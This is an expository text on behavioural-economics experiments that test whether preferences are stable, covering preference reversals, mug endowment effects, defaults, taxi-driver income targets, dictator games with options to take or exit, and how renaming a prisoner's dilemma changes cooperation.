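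This contradiction might mean that his preferences are cyclic, so that he prefers the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to 450 points, and 450 points to the P bet. It could also mean that procedure invariance fails, because pricing bets and choosing between them produce different rankings. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, distinguished these explanations by also offering people choices between each bet and a sum of cash between their prices for the two bets. Someone who prices the $ bet above the cash but chooses the cash over the $ bet has overpriced the bet. Overpricing of the $ bet accounted for about two-thirds of the reversals, and cyclic preferences for only a tenth.

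Lichtenstein and Slovic had offered an explanation for such overpricing. People price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for the chance of not winning it, but they adjust too little. The bigger the prize, the more they overprice the bet. When they choose between bets, they pay more attention to the probabilities.

Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the effect among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino, not only among students playing for points. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (first published in 1979), set out to show that it had no relevance to economics. They controlled for confusion and other possible flaws, and tested whether real money made a difference. When participants played for real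 money, they put a higher price on the $ bet in 70% of the cases where they had chosen the P bet, compared with 56% when they did not play for real money. The opposite reversal remained uncommon.

Later economists have asked how much of this could be random error. Even a person with a stable ranking will sometimes contradict themselves if their choices and prices vary from one occasion to the next. Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by a combination of noisy choice and the method of asking. Loomes and Pogrebna allowed for preferences that vary at random and still found that choosing and pricing seemed to draw on quite different mental processes. People were fairly consistent within each task.

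### Mugs and the people who own them

In the endowment effect, people want more for an object they own than they would have paid to get it. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to half of a class of 44 Cornell students and opened a market. Because the mugs were assigned at random, about half of the 22 should have been sold to students who valued them more. In four rounds of trading, the students traded four, one, two and two mugs. The median owner wanted about $5.25, and the median non-owner would pay at most $2.75. The same students had already traded tokens with a fixed cash value about as often as theory predicts, so they understood how the market worked.

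Some gap between buying and selling prices is compatible with a fixed utility function, because a person who has just received a mug is slightly richer. In another experiment, they therefore added a group of "choosers", who owned nothing and said, for each of a series of prices, whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Sellers and choosers faced the same outcomes, a mug or cash, but the median seller wanted $7.12, while the median chooser switched to the money at $3.12. Buyers offered $2.87. In prospect theory, the difference comes from the reference point, because a seller counts giving up the mug as a loss, a chooser counts receiving it as a gain, and people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, a pattern called loss aversion.

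Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler thought that the experimental procedure might be responsible for the gap between buying and selling prices. Participants often have to name a price under an unfamiliar rule, and someone used to haggling may ask high and bid low even though that doesn't help them. In *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap* (2005), they trained participants in the pricing rule, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous. The gap for mugs disappeared. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the procedure and also found no gap for mugs, but they found a persistent gap for the lottery tickets that participants had priced during practice. If the training had worked only by correcting a misunderstanding of the pricing rule, it should have closed both gaps.

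In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectible items and offered to swap it for the other. Because he assigned the items at random, about half of the people should have accepted. Professional dealers swapped about 45% of the time and ordinary visitors about 23%, but visitors who traded often behaved much like dealers. This comparison can't show that experience removes the effect, because people less attached to their possessions may be more likely to take up trading. When List later randomly assigned people to gain trading experience, the experience made them more willing to swap.

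Thaler and Imas reran the main experiment from each chapter for the 2025 edition of Thaler's book *The Winner's Curse*. According to *Behavioral Economics Anomalies*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave, effectively all the anomalies in the original columns held up, including preference reversals and the endowment effect. Thaler helped discover some of these effects, so he is not a neutral judge, but he and Imas have put their instructions and data online. Their results make it unlikely that the effects were flukes. They don't settle the argument with Plott and Zeiler, who also found a gap when they used the older procedures but objected to the procedures themselves.

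### Options that take effect if nobody chooses

A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan. Employees could still leave the plan or change how much they saved. Among employees hired after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it. Many of the new employees kept the default contribution of 3% of pay and the default investment fund, which few earlier employees had chosen.

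If a default is just a way of asking people what they want, these employees violated procedure invariance. But filling in forms takes time, and someone who puts it off may still have stable preferences about saving. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) reduced that effort to a click. They asked people online whether they would be organ donors and let them change the preselected answer. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82% did, and when there was no default, 79% did. The choice was hypothetical and concerned other people's welfare, but this was equally true in all three conditions.

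Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 comparisons and found that defaults had a large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with wide variation between studies. The effect on savings fades over time. Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed employees in nine American savings plans and accounted for job changes and withdrawals. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income. For many people, the default seems to have affected the timing of saving more than the eventual amount.

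### Do taxi drivers stop when they reach a target?

Reference points may also affect how long people work. In the 1990s, a typical New York taxi driver rented a cab for a twelve-hour shift, kept the fares and could stop early. Weather and conventions made some days busier than others. A driver who cares about total income and total leisure should work longer on busy days and less on slow ones, since one good day hardly makes them richer overall.

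Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, found from trip sheets that drivers worked fewer hours when hourly earnings were higher. In most estimates, hours fell by between 0.2% and 1% for each 1% rise in hourly earnings. The researchers suggested that drivers set themselves a daily income target and feel a shortfall as a loss, so they stop early on busy days because they reach the target sooner. By the researchers' calculation, drivers could have earned about 5% more by spreading the same total hours evenly across days.

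Recording errors can bias such estimates. Hourly earnings are income divided by hours, so a driver who writes down too few hours will seem to have had a short and lucrative day. Camerer and colleagues partly dealt with this by using what other drivers earned on the same day. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Henry Farber instead used the trip sheets of 21 drivers to test what predicted whether a driver would stop after each fare. Hours worked so far predicted stopping well, and income so far added little. Crawford and Meng (2011) reanalysed his data, assuming that each driver's targets reflected their usual income and hours on that day of the week. They found evidence of targets for both income and hours.

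Taxi meters later began recording every trip electronically. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, Farber (2015) used these records from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers generally worked longer when earnings were higher, by about 0.5% for each 1% rise in earnings. Few drivers worked much less when earnings rose. New drivers who responded poorly to earnings were more likely to quit, and those who stayed improved with experience. This is strong evidence that most drivers do not work to a fixed daily target.

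Income targets may still play a smaller part. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Reference Points*, used the same kind of electronic records to test whether it matters when in a shift drivers earn their money. An unusually good hour made drivers more likely to stop if it had just happened, but had much less effect if it came early in the shift. A utility function that depends only on the day's total income and hours cannot produce this pattern, because it ignores when the money was earned. Thakral and Tô suggest that drivers do have a reference point, but that it adjusts during the shift, with a delay. By the evening, a driver who had a good morning has come to expect a good day. This would explain why drivers work longer on days that are busy throughout but still tend to go home after a sudden windfall.

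### When the context carries information

Some of these effects may arise because people learn something from the context. McKenzie and colleagues point out that what speakers know or believe affects which of two equivalent descriptions they choose. People are more likely to call a cup half empty if it used to be full, and to describe a research team by its successes if they think it is a good team. When a doctor says that 85% of patients survive a treatment, rather than that 15% die, the patient can reasonably guess that the treatment does better than the alternatives. A patient who then becomes keener on the treatment has changed their beliefs about it, without necessarily changing how they rank outcomes.

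In *Options as Information* (2014), Sher and McKenzie tested whether such guesses are enough to produce an anomaly. They used a reversal involving two applicants for a job that required a special programming language. Candidate A had written 10 programs in the language and had better university grades than Candidate B, who had written 70. People who evaluated both candidates together offered B the higher salary, but when each person evaluated only one candidate, A got higher offers.

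The study had one person form the beliefs and another use them to set a salary. Participants called modelers first saw applicant A, applicant B or both, and set salaries. Each modeler then estimated how many programs applicants with low, average and high experience would have written. The estimates depended heavily on which applicants the modeler had seen. Few people know how many programs is a lot in an unfamiliar language, and someone who has seen only an applicant who has written 10 has little reason to think that 10 is low.

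Each modeler's estimates then went to a different participant, called a recipient, as background information about the applicants. Every recipient evaluated only one candidate, yet the reversal reappeared. Recipients offered A a higher salary than B when their estimates came from modelers who had seen one candidate, and B a higher salary than A when the estimates came from modelers who had seen both. If seeing the candidates side by side affected salaries only in some way unrelated to beliefs, the reversal should have vanished. The beliefs were therefore sufficient to produce it, although the original participants may have had other reasons as well.

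The same method reproduced a framing effect. Modelers who read about a basketball player's "shots made" gave lower estimates of how often the average player scores than modelers who read about "shots missed". Recipients who got estimates from the "shots made" group rated the player more highly, although all recipients read the same neutral description of the player. In experiments like these, the researcher picks the wording at random, so it carries no real information, but participants cannot know that.

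Information also explains part of the default effect. People who favour organ donation are more likely to make donation the default, so a default can work as a recommendation. An employee who doesn't know how much to save may reasonably assume that the company chose a 3% default for a reason. Plott and Zeiler similarly suggest that people in the mug experiments may take the experimenter's gift as a hint that it is the better of the two items.

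The disease problem is harder to explain this way, because the sure option and the gamble are worded alike within each version. Talking about lives saved would have to signal that the speaker recommends the sure option over the gamble, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established this. It is also hard to see what people could learn about a bet from being asked for its price when they already know every prize and probability. Taxi drivers see their daily fares directly, so they have no speaker's wording to interpret.

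### When the question is hard

The other explanation is that people have stable preferences but make errors because they find it difficult to work out what an option is worth to them. Ryan Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk from lotteries while keeping the arithmetic. His participants put values on sets of 100 boxes containing money. In a lottery, the participant gets the contents of one box chosen at random. In what Oprea called a deterministic mirror, the participant gets the average amount in the 100 boxes for certain. If 10 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery is a 10% chance of $25, while the mirror pays $2.50.

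No attitude to risk can justify valuing that mirror at anything but $2.50. Yet participants overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued those with many, much as people overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones. They also showed something like loss aversion with mirrors. People who showed these patterns strongly with lotteries tended to do so with mirrors too. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had attributed to preferences about risk is a response to complexity. A person who isn't sure what a set of boxes is worth may give an answer near the middle of the range, which will be too high when few boxes are full and too low when most are.

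Critics replied that many participants had not understood what a mirror was. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants had answered at least one comprehension question wrongly. Lotteries and mirrors looked almost alike on the screen, so participants who missed the difference would value them alike. Among those who made no mistakes, the typical valuation of a mirror was close to its true value, while valuations of lotteries still showed the patterns that prospect theory predicts. Researchers also disagreed over whether to compare averages or medians, because a minority of badly confused people can pull the average far from the correct answer without moving the median.

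That reanalysis seriously weakens Oprea's claim that risk plays little part, but it does less damage to the broader idea that difficulty distorts valuations. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people how sure they were of their valuations of ordinary lotteries. The study used no mirrors, so misunderstanding them cannot explain its results. People who were less sure responded less to changes in the probabilities, as one would expect if they were falling back on a middling answer.

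Difficulty could explain a good part of preference reversals. Pricing a bet is harder than choosing between two, and a $ bet leaves more room for overpricing than a P bet. The student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview could have won at most 400 points on the P bet but 1,600 on the $ bet, for which his bids ranged from 500 to 650. Difficulty may also contribute to the gap in mug prices, since people who don't know what a mug is worth to them may play safe by asking a high price when selling and offering a low one when buying. An employee who finds it hard to work out how much to save also has a good reason to keep the default.

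Random error does not explain the results of the disease problem. If most people had a stable preference for the sure option and made occasional mistakes, it should still have been more popular under both descriptions. Mistakes could have brought its share closer to 50%, but they could not have produced 72% under one description and 22% under the other. The wording must have pushed people in a particular direction. Complexity might still matter if people use a shortcut to answer a hard question and the wording determines which shortcut they use. In a related point about measurement, Thaler and Imas note that people who rely on shortcuts in a complicated situation can behave more predictably than they would in a simple one.

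A daily income target could be a shortcut of this kind for a new taxi driver, who can't easily tell whether tomorrow will be busier than today. Farber found that drivers respond better to earnings as they gain experience, which fits this account. It is less clear why a driver would find it harder to decide when to stop after a good final hour than after an equally good morning.

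## Generosity that depends on which options are available

In the dictator games described so far, people could give money away or keep it. Outside the laboratory, they can often also take money from others or avoid the person asking for it. When experimenters added these options to the dictator game, many people stopped giving.

### What a new option can change

Suppose a dictator's ranking is menu independent, meaning that adding an option doesn't change the order of the old ones. If she always chooses the option she ranks highest, adding an option may lead her to choose the new one, but it won't make her switch from one old option to another.

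If preferences are stable, adding an option cannot raise the share of people who choose any of the old ones. Suppose 70 of 100 dictators give something and 30 give nothing, and the experimenter then also lets them take a dollar from the recipient. The number who neither give nor take can fall, because some of the 30 may take the dollar. But if it rises to 45, at least 15 people have switched from giving something to giving nothing, although both options were available from the start. This test works whatever the dictators care about.

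The utility functions that economists usually fit to giving make a stronger prediction. In Fehr and Schmidt's model and in Andreoni and Miller's functions, a dictator's utility rises with the gift up to a preferred amount, then falls. Someone who most prefers to give $2 would rather give $1 than nothing, and would rather give nothing than take $1. Adding options to take money should therefore change the choices only of people who would otherwise have given nothing.

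A person who gives $2 when she can't take anything, but takes $1 when she can, does not fit these functions. She may still have a ranking that doesn't depend on the menu, with taking $1 at the top, giving $2 below it and giving nothing at the bottom. That ranking would be strange, but a single utility function could represent it.

### Letting dictators take money

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) paired students at the University of Maryland and gave each student $5, plus another $5 to the dictator in each pair. In the baseline version, dictators could pass on any part of the extra $5 in steps of 50 cents. A second group of dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, and a third group could also take up to $5.

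| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could only give | 24 | 17 (71%) | $1.33 |
| Could also take $1 | 46 | 16 (35%) | $0.33 |
| Could also take up to $5 | 50 | 5 (10%) | −$2.48 |
| Could also take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 3 (6%) | −$1.00 |

Merely allowing dictators to take a dollar halved the share who gave anything. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts no change.

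The share of dictators who gave exactly nothing also seems to have risen when they could take $1, which would violate menu independence. In the baseline, 7 of 24 (29%) gave nothing. Among the 46 who could take $1, List's averages imply that about 10 took it and about 20 (43%) neither gave nor took.

These numbers are in some doubt because *Dictator giving and taking* (Drouvelis, 2023) reports the average transfer in List's $1 version as 9 cents, not 33. That would mean about 20 dictators took the dollar and there was no violation. But List notes that nearly twice as many dictators took $5 as took $1. If 20 took $1, nearly 40 of the 50 must have taken $5, and the average transfer in that version would have been far lower than −$2.48. So the estimate that 10 took the dollar is more plausible. Even then, the evidence is weak, because the baseline had only 24 dictators, so the gap between 29%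 and 43% could easily be chance, and because no dictator saw both menus.

When dictators could take up to $5, giving almost disappeared, and the median dictator took $4.50. This fits a fixed ranking that puts taking $5 at the top, but such a ranking does not easily explain why people would give a stranger money when they couldn't take any.

In the last version, List first had dictators and recipients sort mail for a charity for half an hour, and paid dictators $10 and recipients $5 for the work. The options and payoffs were the same as when dictators could take up to $5 of unearned money, but 31 of the 47 dictators neither gave nor took, and only 13 took anything. No function of the payoffs and the available options can explain this difference, because both were the same.

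### Students, Danish adults and Botswana

Nicholas Bardsley ran similar experiments before List but published them later, in *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?* (2008). In one, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. In another, they could only take, so the most generous option was to take nothing. According to the usual utility functions, anyone who gives in the ordinary game should choose that option. But the share who took nothing was significantly smaller than the share who gave in the ordinary game.

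One possible explanation is that dictators aren't sure whose money it is. Nobody has earned the money in a standard dictator game, and a dictator who is allowed to take from the recipient's share might conclude that the whole sum is hers. *Give and Take in Dictator Games* (Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2012) tested this online with 430 dictators from the general adult population of Denmark. Each pair had 300 kroner, about $50, of which the dictator provisionally held 200 and the recipient 100. In half the games the money was a windfall. In the other half, each player had earned 150 kroner by counting coloured cells in a grid, so both had an equal claim to the total.

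Allowing dictators to take up to 100 kroner reduced the share who gave something from 74% to 34% when the money was a windfall, and from 71% to 36% when the players had earned it. Uncertainty about ownership therefore can't explain the effect. The drop was similar for men and women, older and younger people, and people with more and less education.

These results also count against List's suspicion that, with full anonymity and suitable wording, nearly everyone would take all they could. The Danish participants were anonymous to both the researchers and each other, yet the median dictator neither gave nor took anything, and on average dictators took only about a fifth of what they could have.

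Drouvelis repeated List's experiment with students at the University of Botswana. This was a better test of menu independence because it used larger samples and randomly assigned students to menus within each session. When dictators could only give, 4 of 53 gave nothing. When another 53 could also take one pula, worth about nine cents, roughly 14 gave nothing. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Only about five people took the pula, so most of the fall in giving came from people choosing zero, an option on both menus.

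The violation disappeared when dictators could take up to ten pula. Five of the 59 dictators gave nothing, about the same share as in the baseline, and about 16 took money. A small opportunity to take may make giving nothing look acceptable, while a larger one tempts the same people to take. Still, 64% gave something, a far larger share than in Maryland.

Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, suspected that dictators are easily swayed because the game is unlike anything in their lives. They let some recipients choose whether to enter the game, because people in ordinary life often ask for help before anyone gives it. A random device decided for the other recipients. A recipient who stayed out kept €5, and the dictator kept €15. If the recipient entered, the dictator could give up to €8 or, in some versions, take up to €3. The participants were 288 students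 in the Czech Republic, half of them dictators.

Allowing dictators to take money from passive recipients reduced the share who gave from 64% to 42%. When recipients had chosen to enter, the share fell only from 50% to 43%. Abraham and Krčál take this as preliminary evidence that results are steadier in a more realistic game, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. Dictators who could take were about equally likely to give in both cases. The drop was smaller with willing recipients because fewer dictators gave to them when taking was not allowed. The average transfer fell more with willing recipients, by about €2 compared with €1.50.

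| Experiment | Most a dictator could take | Gave something when they could only give | Gave something when they could also take |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | $1 | 71% | 35% |
| List | $5 | 71% | 10% |
| Cappelen and colleagues, windfall | 100 kroner | 74% | 34% |
| Cappelen and colleagues, earned | 100 kroner | 71% | 36% |
| Drouvelis | 1 pula | 92% | 64% |
| Drouvelis | 10 pula | 92% | 64% |
| Abraham and Krčál, passive recipients | €3 | 64% | 42% |
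| Abraham and Krčál, willing recipients | €3 | 50% | 43% |

Among the Czech dictators with passive recipients, the share giving exactly nothing fell from 36% to at most 26% when taking was allowed, so the people who stopped giving may have started taking. Their choices therefore did not violate menu independence in the way the Botswana students' choices did, though they still contradict Fehr and Schmidt's model. The fall in giving is thus robust, but the evidence that people reorder the original options comes mainly from experiments where dictators could take only a trivial amount.

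Engel's meta-analysis of dictator games found no significant effect on giving when dictators could also take from the recipient. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) repeated the analysis in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* and reproduced most of Engel's results, but they disagreed with how he had coded the take option and found that it reduced giving substantially.

### Describing the whole game as taking

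Adding an option to take changes the possible final payoffs, but describing the whole game as taking does not. Suppose a dictator is to divide $10. The experimenter can hand her the money and ask how much she wants to give, or hand it to the recipient and ask how much she wants to take. She can choose any division either way.

People are more generous when they decide how much to take from someone than when they decide how much to give. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) pooled 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions and found that dictators left recipients about 35.5% of the money when taking, compared with 27.5% when giving. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations, which is fairly small. It was larger when participants had earned the money or when the recipient was a charity.

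Both effects could arise because people dislike taking. A dictator who has to take to get anything takes less than she would have kept if the money had started out as hers. A dictator who can either give or take may feel that she has done the recipient a favour by not taking. If leaving $5 alone feels like giving $5, she has less reason to give more.

Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2014), in *Taking, giving, and impure altruism in dictator games*, show that this could account for List's results if not taking a dollar feels the same as giving one. They tested this condition by varying how much dictators had to take to reach a given division, while keeping the possible final payoffs the same. If the two were equivalent, this should have made no difference, but recipients ended up with more when dictators had to take more to reach the same division. Korenok and colleagues concluded that people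 dislike taking more than they enjoy giving, and that List was right that existing models can't explain his results.

### Avoiding the choice

Some people give when they face a clear choice but would rather avoid having to choose. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) had dictators choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the simplest version, the recipient got $1 if the dictator took $6, and $5 if the dictator took $5. About three-quarters chose $5 each.

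In another version, there was an even chance that the recipient's payoffs were swapped, and dictators could find out for free by clicking a button.

| Dictator's choice | Recipient gets, if interests conflict | Recipient gets, if interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | $1 | $5 |
| $5 | $5 | $1 |

A dictator who prefers the equal split to $6 and $1 should click the button. If interests conflict, she can choose $5, and if they agree, she can take the $6 without hurting the recipient. If she doesn't click, she risks leaving the recipient with $1, an outcome she would have given up a dollar to prevent. Yet nearly half of the dictators did not click. When interests did conflict, fewer than four in ten chose the equal split. Many of those who had chosen it in the simplest version must have cared about something other than the two payoffs, since clicking would have let them secure the result they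 supposedly preferred.

People don't use every excuse they get. Dana, Weber and Kuang also tried a version in which a computer might decide if the dictator was slow, so the recipient could never be sure who was responsible. When later experimenters added the same feature to games where people were responding to another player's trust or to a theft, it did not change their behavior. Perhaps people feel less need for an excuse, or a stronger obligation, when the other person has already done something to them.

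Others will pay to avoid choosing whether to share. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) offered dictators with $10 the chance to leave with $9, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never hear about the game. A selfish dictator should stay and keep the $10, while a generous one should prefer staying and giving $1 to leaving, since she ends up with $9 either way. So nobody who cares only about the payoffs should leave, unless they would rather the recipient got nothing. But Breitmoser and Vorjohann (2022) report in *Fairness-based Altruism* that in experiments of this kind, between 20% and 60% of participants would share if they had to play but leave if they can.

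The price of leaving affects who leaves. Someone who would feel obliged to give $3 saves $2 by paying $1 to leave, while someone who would give nothing loses $1. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012) found that when they made leaving less attractive, more people stayed but the average gift fell, because the additional people who stayed mostly gave little or nothing. The option of paying to leave therefore tends to attract the people who would have given most, although they are not necessarily the people who most want to give.

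In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier (2012) looked for the same reluctance outside the laboratory. They sent fundraisers door to door in the suburbs of Chicago. Some households received a flyer on their doorknob beforehand, telling them when the fundraiser would visit. People who enjoy giving could then plan to be home, while people who only dislike saying no could go out or not answer the door.

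The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%. Some flyers also had a box people could tick to decline a visit, and these reduced giving by 28% to 42%. Most of the lost donations were smaller than $10. This suggests that many small donors had been giving to end an awkward conversation, since a dislike of callers in general wouldn't explain why mainly small donations disappeared. The researchers estimated that refusing a fundraiser for an in-state charity felt as bad as losing $3.80. They also calculated that the campaign left the people it approached slightly worse off on average, even counting the pleasure of those who liked to give.

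In *Avoiding the Ask*, James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman (2017) found a similar pattern at a supermarket. When Salvation Army fundraisers said "please give" rather than just ringing a bell, many more shoppers donated, but many others went out of their way to use a different door. In a laboratory experiment, Klinowski (2015) told people about a large donation that someone else had made. Hearing about it before deciding whether to accept an invitation to donate tended to make people decline, while hearing about it after accepting led them to give relatively large amounts.

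### Artefact, image or menu-dependent preference

The sceptical explanation is that giving in dictator games is an artefact of the experiment. A person in authority hands a student some money and asks whether she would like to share it, so she concludes that she is supposed to. If the instructions mention taking, she concludes that taking is acceptable too. Bardsley took this possibility seriously, and List thinks dictators practically have to give when they face the standard menu. Todd Cherry and colleagues (2002) provide some support for this view in *Hardnose the Dictator*. When dictators had earned their money and even the experimenters could not tell who gave what, 92% to 97% gave nothing.

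Cappelen and colleagues' results make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. Their participants were also anonymous, had also earned their money, and had no experimenter in the room, but 71% gave something when they couldn't take. In Cherry and colleagues' experiment, only the dictators had earned anything, so keeping all of it may have seemed fair. An experimenter's instructions also can't explain why people in Chicago stopped answering the door.

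People may still infer from a menu what others expect of them. Abraham and Krčál asked dictators how much they thought recipients expected to receive. When recipients were passive, dictators thought on average that recipients expected to gain about €1 if dictators could only give, and to lose about 70 cents if dictators could take. A dictator with a fixed wish not to disappoint people would then give less when taking was possible, because she believed recipients expected less. But the dictators answered after choosing, and some may have adjusted their answers to justify what they had done.

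Another possibility is that people want to avoid looking completely selfish, to others or to themselves. A dictator in List's experiment might care only about her own money, except that choosing the most selfish available option feels as bad to her as losing $2. If she can only give, keeping everything is worth $10 − $2 = $8 to her and giving 50 cents is worth $9.50, so she gives 50 cents. If she can also take $1, taking it is worth $11 − $2 = $9, and keeping her $10 is now worth $10 because it is no longer the most selfish option. She therefore neither gives nor takes. Her ranking of keeping $10 and giving 50 cents has reversed, even though her concern for her image has stayed the same.

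This rule explains why the option to take a trivial amount could increase the number of people who give nothing. A dictator who followed it and could take up to $5 would take $4.50, as List's median dictator did. But the rule also predicts tiny gifts, whereas those who gave in List's baseline gave $1.88 on average. It would fit these gifts only if the discomfort faded gradually as the choice moved away from the most selfish option, or if dictators also cared about the recipient.

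The exit experiments suggest that dictators minded recipients knowing about the decision and being disappointed by it, even though recipients would never find out who had made it. Dana, Cain and Dawes also ran a version in which recipients would never learn that anyone had decided how much to give them, whether or not the dictator stayed. Almost nobody paid to leave. If dictators had mainly wanted to avoid seeing themselves as selfish, they should have been just as keen to leave in this version.

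The remaining explanation is that people's view of a fair outcome depends on the available options, much as the politeness of taking an apple depends on what else is in the basket. Breitmoser and Vorjohann developed such a model from prospect theory. Their dictator cares about the recipient's well-being, measured from a reference point that depends partly on the least the recipient could end up with. Adding an option to take money from the recipient lowers that minimum, so the dictator wants to give less. Below the reference point, each further dollar the recipient loses matters less to the dictator than the one before, so a dictator who takes at all will tend to take as much as possible. The model can also explain why dictators pay to leave the game, because a recipient who never hears of it forms no expectations for the dictator to disappoint.

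Breitmoser and Vorjohann tested the model on about 6,500 decisions by 981 people in nine earlier experiments. When they fitted the model to some experiments and used it to predict choices in others, it predicted better than the kind of function Andreoni and Miller used. Adding pleasure in giving or dislike of inequality to that function did not improve its predictions.

In the taking games, a concern for image and a menu-dependent idea of fairness predict much the same behaviour, since both make giving nothing more attractive when a worse option is available. The model's success therefore doesn't show which of them explains the behaviour. The model also leaves out where the money came from, although Breitmoser and Vorjohann think this would be easy to add. It treats the last two versions of List's experiment as the same game, but most dictators took money when it was a windfall and only 13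 of 47 did when the players had earned it.

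## The same game under a different name

Letting dictators take money changed their options, but renaming a game changes neither the options nor the payoffs. A name therefore shouldn't matter to someone whose utility depends only on payoffs. However, the best-known renaming experiments used a game in which each player has to guess what the other will do, so a new name might change what players want or only what they guess.

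### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Reputation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, earning 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who care only about their own money will therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

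In theory, repeating the game a known number of times makes no difference. Selfish players will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to build goodwill in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, a selfish player may still cooperate early if they think the other player will cooperate in return.

In *The Name of the Game*, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had 48 male Stanford undergraduates play seven rounds of a game. They called it the Community Game for some students and the Wall Street Game for the others. Roughly two-thirds cooperated in the Community Game and one-third in the Wall Street Game. In *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, Bernold and colleagues (2023) put the difference at 34.6 percentage points. According to the blog summary *Paper – The name of the game* (2012), the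 gap was already large in the first round, before anyone could react to the other player's moves.

Reputation, by contrast, did not predict who would cooperate. Students whose dormitory resident assistants expected them to cooperate were no more likely to do so than the others. Liberman and colleagues found the same with Israeli air force trainees and their instructors. According to Coconote's *Pre-Read Week 6* (2025), a set of reading notes, the trainees played five rounds of either the "Kommuna Game" or the "Bursa Game", after the Hebrew word for stock exchange. People who knew the players also underestimated the effect of the name. Even when they considered both names in turn, they expected a difference of only 15 to 20 points, about half the actual one.

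Players' characters may still have made a difference. With 48 students, the experiment could have detected only a large gap between those with good and bad reputations. A resident assistant's impression of a student is also a crude measure of that student's preferences.

Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Some used a public goods game, which is like a prisoner's dilemma for several people. Players decide how much to contribute to a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among them. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own money. The table shows six of the experiments that Bernold and colleagues list. A positive number means people cooperated or contributed more under the first name.

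| Names compared | Game | Participants | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community and Wall Street (2004) | Prisoner's dilemma | 48 | +34.6 |
| Community and no special name (2004) | Public goods | 40 | +20.7 |
| Community and Stock Exchange (2009) | Public goods | 93 | −0.5 |
| Community and Stock Market (2012) | Prisoner's dilemma | 448 | +18.5 |
| Teamwork and Paying Taxes (2014) | Public goods | 528 | +8.7 |
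| Community and Banker (2015) | Prisoner's dilemma | 52 | −8.9 |

Bernold and colleagues list only two of these differences, 34.6 and 18.5 points, as statistically significant. The 18.5-point figure is probably the better guide, since it comes from a much larger experiment in which people played only once and so had no reason to build up goodwill.

Several of the experiments that found no clear effect compared the Community name with no special name, which may be the wrong comparison. Christoph Engel and David Rand (2014) found that people cooperated more after reading a cooperative description of the game than after reading a competitive one, and that people who read a neutral description behaved like those who read the cooperative one. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019) cite this result in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*. If most people already treat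 an unnamed game as cooperative, calling it the Community Game won't increase cooperation much.

### How a name could matter to someone with fixed preferences

Fehr and Schmidt's utility function subtracts a penalty for inequality from a player's own payoff. A player whose α and β are both 0.6 has the following utilities in the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
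|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 − 0.6 × 5 = −3 |
| She defects | 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2 | 1 |

She would rather cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, so her choice depends on what she expects. Let p be the probability, in her view, that the other player will cooperate. Her expected utility from cooperating is 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3, and from defecting it is 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1. Cooperating is at least as good when

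6p − 3 ≥ p + 1, which means p ≥ 0.8.

Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the other player will cooperate in a game named after Wall Street, and a 90% chance in a game named after a community. In the first game, cooperating has an expected utility of 1.2 and defecting 1.7, so she defects. In the second, cooperating has an expected utility of 2.4 and defecting 1.9, so she cooperates. She chooses differently because she expects the other player to act differently, even though her utility function is the same in both games.

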